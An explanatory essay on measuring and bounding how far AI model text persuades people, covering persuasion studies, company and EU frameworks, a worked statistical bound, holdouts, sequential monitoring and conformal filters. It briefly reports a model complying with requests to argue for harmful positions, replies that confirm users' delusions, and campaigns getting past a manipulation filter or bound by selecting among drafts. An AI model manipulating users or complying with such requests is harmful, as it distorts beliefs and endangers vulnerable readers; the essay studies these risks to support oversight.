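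Despite this difference, the two versions often had about the same effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, and a frightening reply may be a response to a stubborn participant, but they don't justify a verifier treating a low count of cues as a limit on influence.

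Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to argue for clearly harmful positions on request, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including some about mass murder. External testers working for Google DeepMind sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. The requests in the two tests presumably differed. Text that a model refuses to write can't influence anyone, so these rates could be one part of a bound, but they depend heavily on who chose the requests.

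### Other companies and regulators

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potential source of catastrophic risk and rated models partly by comparing them with human persuaders. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the tracked categories because it did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures restrict how the models are used and do not depend on a measured effect on readers.

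OpenAI's criteria exclude many harms that matter for a bound on the influence of text. A few points of opinion change in a close election, or a handful of deaths among vulnerable users, would fall far short of the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI had in mind. Falling short of that threshold is a reason to keep persuasion out of a catastrophe framework, but it isn't evidence that text has little influence.

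The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes the opposite view and lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. This category covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers. The code sets no maximum effect and lets each company define its own risk tiers and decide what is acceptable. The EU's AI Act separately bans certain manipulative practices, but according to Akbulut and colleagues, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator who wanted to apply that ban before anyone was hurt would need a way to predict harm from influence.

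xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses under its own framework. Anthropic has studied persuasion as well. In 2024 it compared arguments by its Claude models with arguments people had written, measuring how far each moved agreement. Its later study of 1.5 million Claude conversations counted signs of distorted beliefs and actions. The first is a comparison between writers and the second is a prevalence. Neither set a limit that would stop a release.

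The British policy experiments, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, have the most useful baseline for a bound. Their control group heard no political argument, so the results measure influence in points. But the institute cannot block a release, and the published effects are averages with no threshold.

### A bound that could be defended

Suppose a developer offers version M of its model to campaigns, which may instruct it to argue for a policy. The developer draws 100 policies at random from a published list and recruits 4,000 people at random from the product's adult British users. Half have four weekly conversations in which M argues for one assigned position. The other half have four conversations about hobbies. A week after the last conversation, the first group agrees with the assigned positions 12 points more than the second.

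That figure is invented, though it is in line with the 9 to 14 points that researchers have measured immediately after single conversations. Suppose also that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that true effects vary between policies with a τ of 5. The 95 percent upper limit for the average over the whole list is then

$$12 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 25^2}{2000} + \frac{5^2}{100}} \approx 13.5$$

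The first term under the root comes from differences between people and the second from having tested only 100 policies. The developer could round up and publish this statement:

> With 95 percent confidence, four weekly conversations of up to ten turns with version M raise agreement with the assigned position by at most 14 points on a 0–100 scale, on average across the listed policies and the product's adult British users. The increase is measured one week after the last conversation, relative to agreement after four non-political conversations. The bound holds only if M is run with the tested instructions, sends the first reply it generates and has no information about the user beyond these conversations. It expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model.

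Each condition is there because a bound without it has failed, or could easily fail:

| Condition | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Agreement with listed policies | Effects on policy opinions are several times those on presidential votes, and don't predict petition signatures |
| Non-political conversations as the baseline | Comparisons with another persuader measure a difference between persuaders |
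| Adult British users | Chatbots moved candidate preferences over three times as far in Canada as in the United States |
| Four conversations of up to ten turns | Effects may add up, and conversations persuade more than short messages |
| One week after the last conversation | Opinions fade at different rates, so a limit for one date doesn't apply to another |
| Version M with the tested instructions | An update added 3.5 points to GPT-4o's effect |
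| First reply only | Choosing the best of 100 drafts can more than double a message's effect |
| No other knowledge of the user | Matching tested advertisements to people raised their effect by up to 70 percent |
| Expiry date | The range for 2020 presidential advertisements would have missed the average one of 2018 |

Fourteen points is a large effect that would delight a campaign and might well lead an election authority to decide that the product is unacceptable. The bound is defensible because it is so loose, and its main use may be to show a regulator what the developer can't promise.

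A limit for a single policy would be higher still. If true effects across policies follow a normal curve, 95 percent of policies should have effects below about 20 points. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality gives about 34 points. Neither limit covers an unusually susceptible reader or rare severe outcomes, for which the developer would need separate evidence.

The 95 percent also covers only chance in who took part and which policies came up, not the possibility that a campaign breaks the conditions, for example by generating 100 replies and sending the best. The developer can prevent some of this by controlling the instructions and returning only one reply per turn, but the premises about readers are harder to enforce.

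### Limits on length and speed

Limiting a model to human speed and reply length would make the data on human persuaders more relevant, but some users need long explanations. A campaign could also get around a limit on reply length by sending many short replies.

A developer could answer both points by limiting total words per user per week and applying the limit only when an operator has told the model to argue for a side. The bound would still not be low, since 200-word messages moved agreement by 6 or 7 points in the British experiments.

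### Holding out some users

A trial before release uses people who know they are in a study. In a randomized holdout, the developer instead measures the effect on real users by withholding a feature from a random few and comparing them with everyone else. With 50,000 people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the holdout would usually detect an average shift of half a point.

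The developer can measure the assistant's influence only relative to what the holdout group gets. If that group keeps the old version of the assistant, the comparison shows only how the update changed its influence. To measure influence compared with reading nothing, the developer has to withhold answers on the subject from some people, who may then ask a different assistant. Many users will also ignore a survey about their opinions, and those who answer may not be representative.

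The most serious objection is ethical, because users come for help and few have agreed to be subjects in an experiment on their political views. Withholding help from someone in a crisis would be indefensible. Akbulut and colleagues also rule out causing real harm to measure it, so they used invented supplements and funds.

Holdouts are easier to defend when the developer is testing an update, because releasing it to a random half of users first exposes nobody to anything they wouldn't have received anyway. Releasing it to everyone at once also changes what millions of people read, but the developer learns nothing about the effect. For subjects where the developer has to withhold answers, it can recruit paid volunteers, as Meta and its academic partners did when they removed political advertisements in 2020, though the volunteers may not resemble other users.

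### Monitoring that allows repeated checks

A developer will want to check the results constantly, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. If the developer runs a standard 5 percent test ten times as the data grow, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent, and it keeps rising with every further check.

Some statistical methods stay valid however often one checks the data, and some of these work like a bet. Suppose the developer has promised that at most one conversation in 10,000 causes a certain harm, and wants to know if the rate has doubled. The developer starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each harmful conversation and multiplies it by about 0.9999 after each harmless one. If the promise is true, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every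 conversation and raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the rate has doubled, the score typically reaches 20 after about 78,000 conversations, 16 of them harmful. For a harm expected once in a million conversations, it takes about 7.8 million conversations, and again about 16 cases. The strongest objection to monitoring for suicides or psychotic episodes is that the alarm comes after people have been hurt. It may never come, because the developer rarely learns what happened to a user who stops writing.

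Sixteen cases are still far fewer than would occur if nobody were counting. The developer could also monitor an earlier, more common event, such as a reply that confirms a delusion, but it would then need evidence of how often such replies lead to harm. A rise in cases might also come from a change in who uses the assistant, and only a comparison group, such as a holdout, can separate that from the effect of the text.

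### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a safeguard's strictness from past cases. Suppose a filter blocks replies that look manipulative, and λ is its strictness. The developer collects n past replies, has people judge which are manipulative, and calculates the share R(λ) that are manipulative and would still get through. It then chooses the least strict setting for which

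$$\frac{n}{n+1}R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the rate it is willing to accept and B is the largest possible loss from one reply, here 1. The expected rate for the next reply is then at most α. With 1,000 replies and a target of 1 percent, the filter may let through at most 9 manipulative ones. The method needs no normal curve, only that a stricter filter never increases the loss and that the next reply is exchangeable with the past ones.

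Exchangeability is again the weak point. A campaign that learns what the filter blocks will write instructions that get past it, and the new replies will no longer resemble the old ones. The developer can recalibrate on recent replies, which helps with gradual change but comes too late for the first successful attack.

The conformal method requires the loss in every past case, but if the loss is how far a text moved one particular reader, nobody can observe it. A developer could treat whole experiments as cases instead. If it tested 100 messages on 800 people each and none had an effect above 10 points, the formula would give an upper limit of just under 1 percent on the chance that the next message has an effect that large. The rule of three gives about 3 percent for the same record. The conformal figure is lower because it holds on average over repeated calibrations, while the rule of three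 gives 95 percent confidence about the underlying rate. Both figures ignore the noise in each experiment.

A guarantee that holds on average can leave the most vulnerable readers unprotected. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as in the Claude data, a filter could fail in every one of those conversations and still meet a 1 percent target. The developer can calibrate separately for people it recognises as vulnerable if it has enough judged replies from such conversations. That would limit what the assistant writes to them, but it wouldn't measure how the remaining text affects them.
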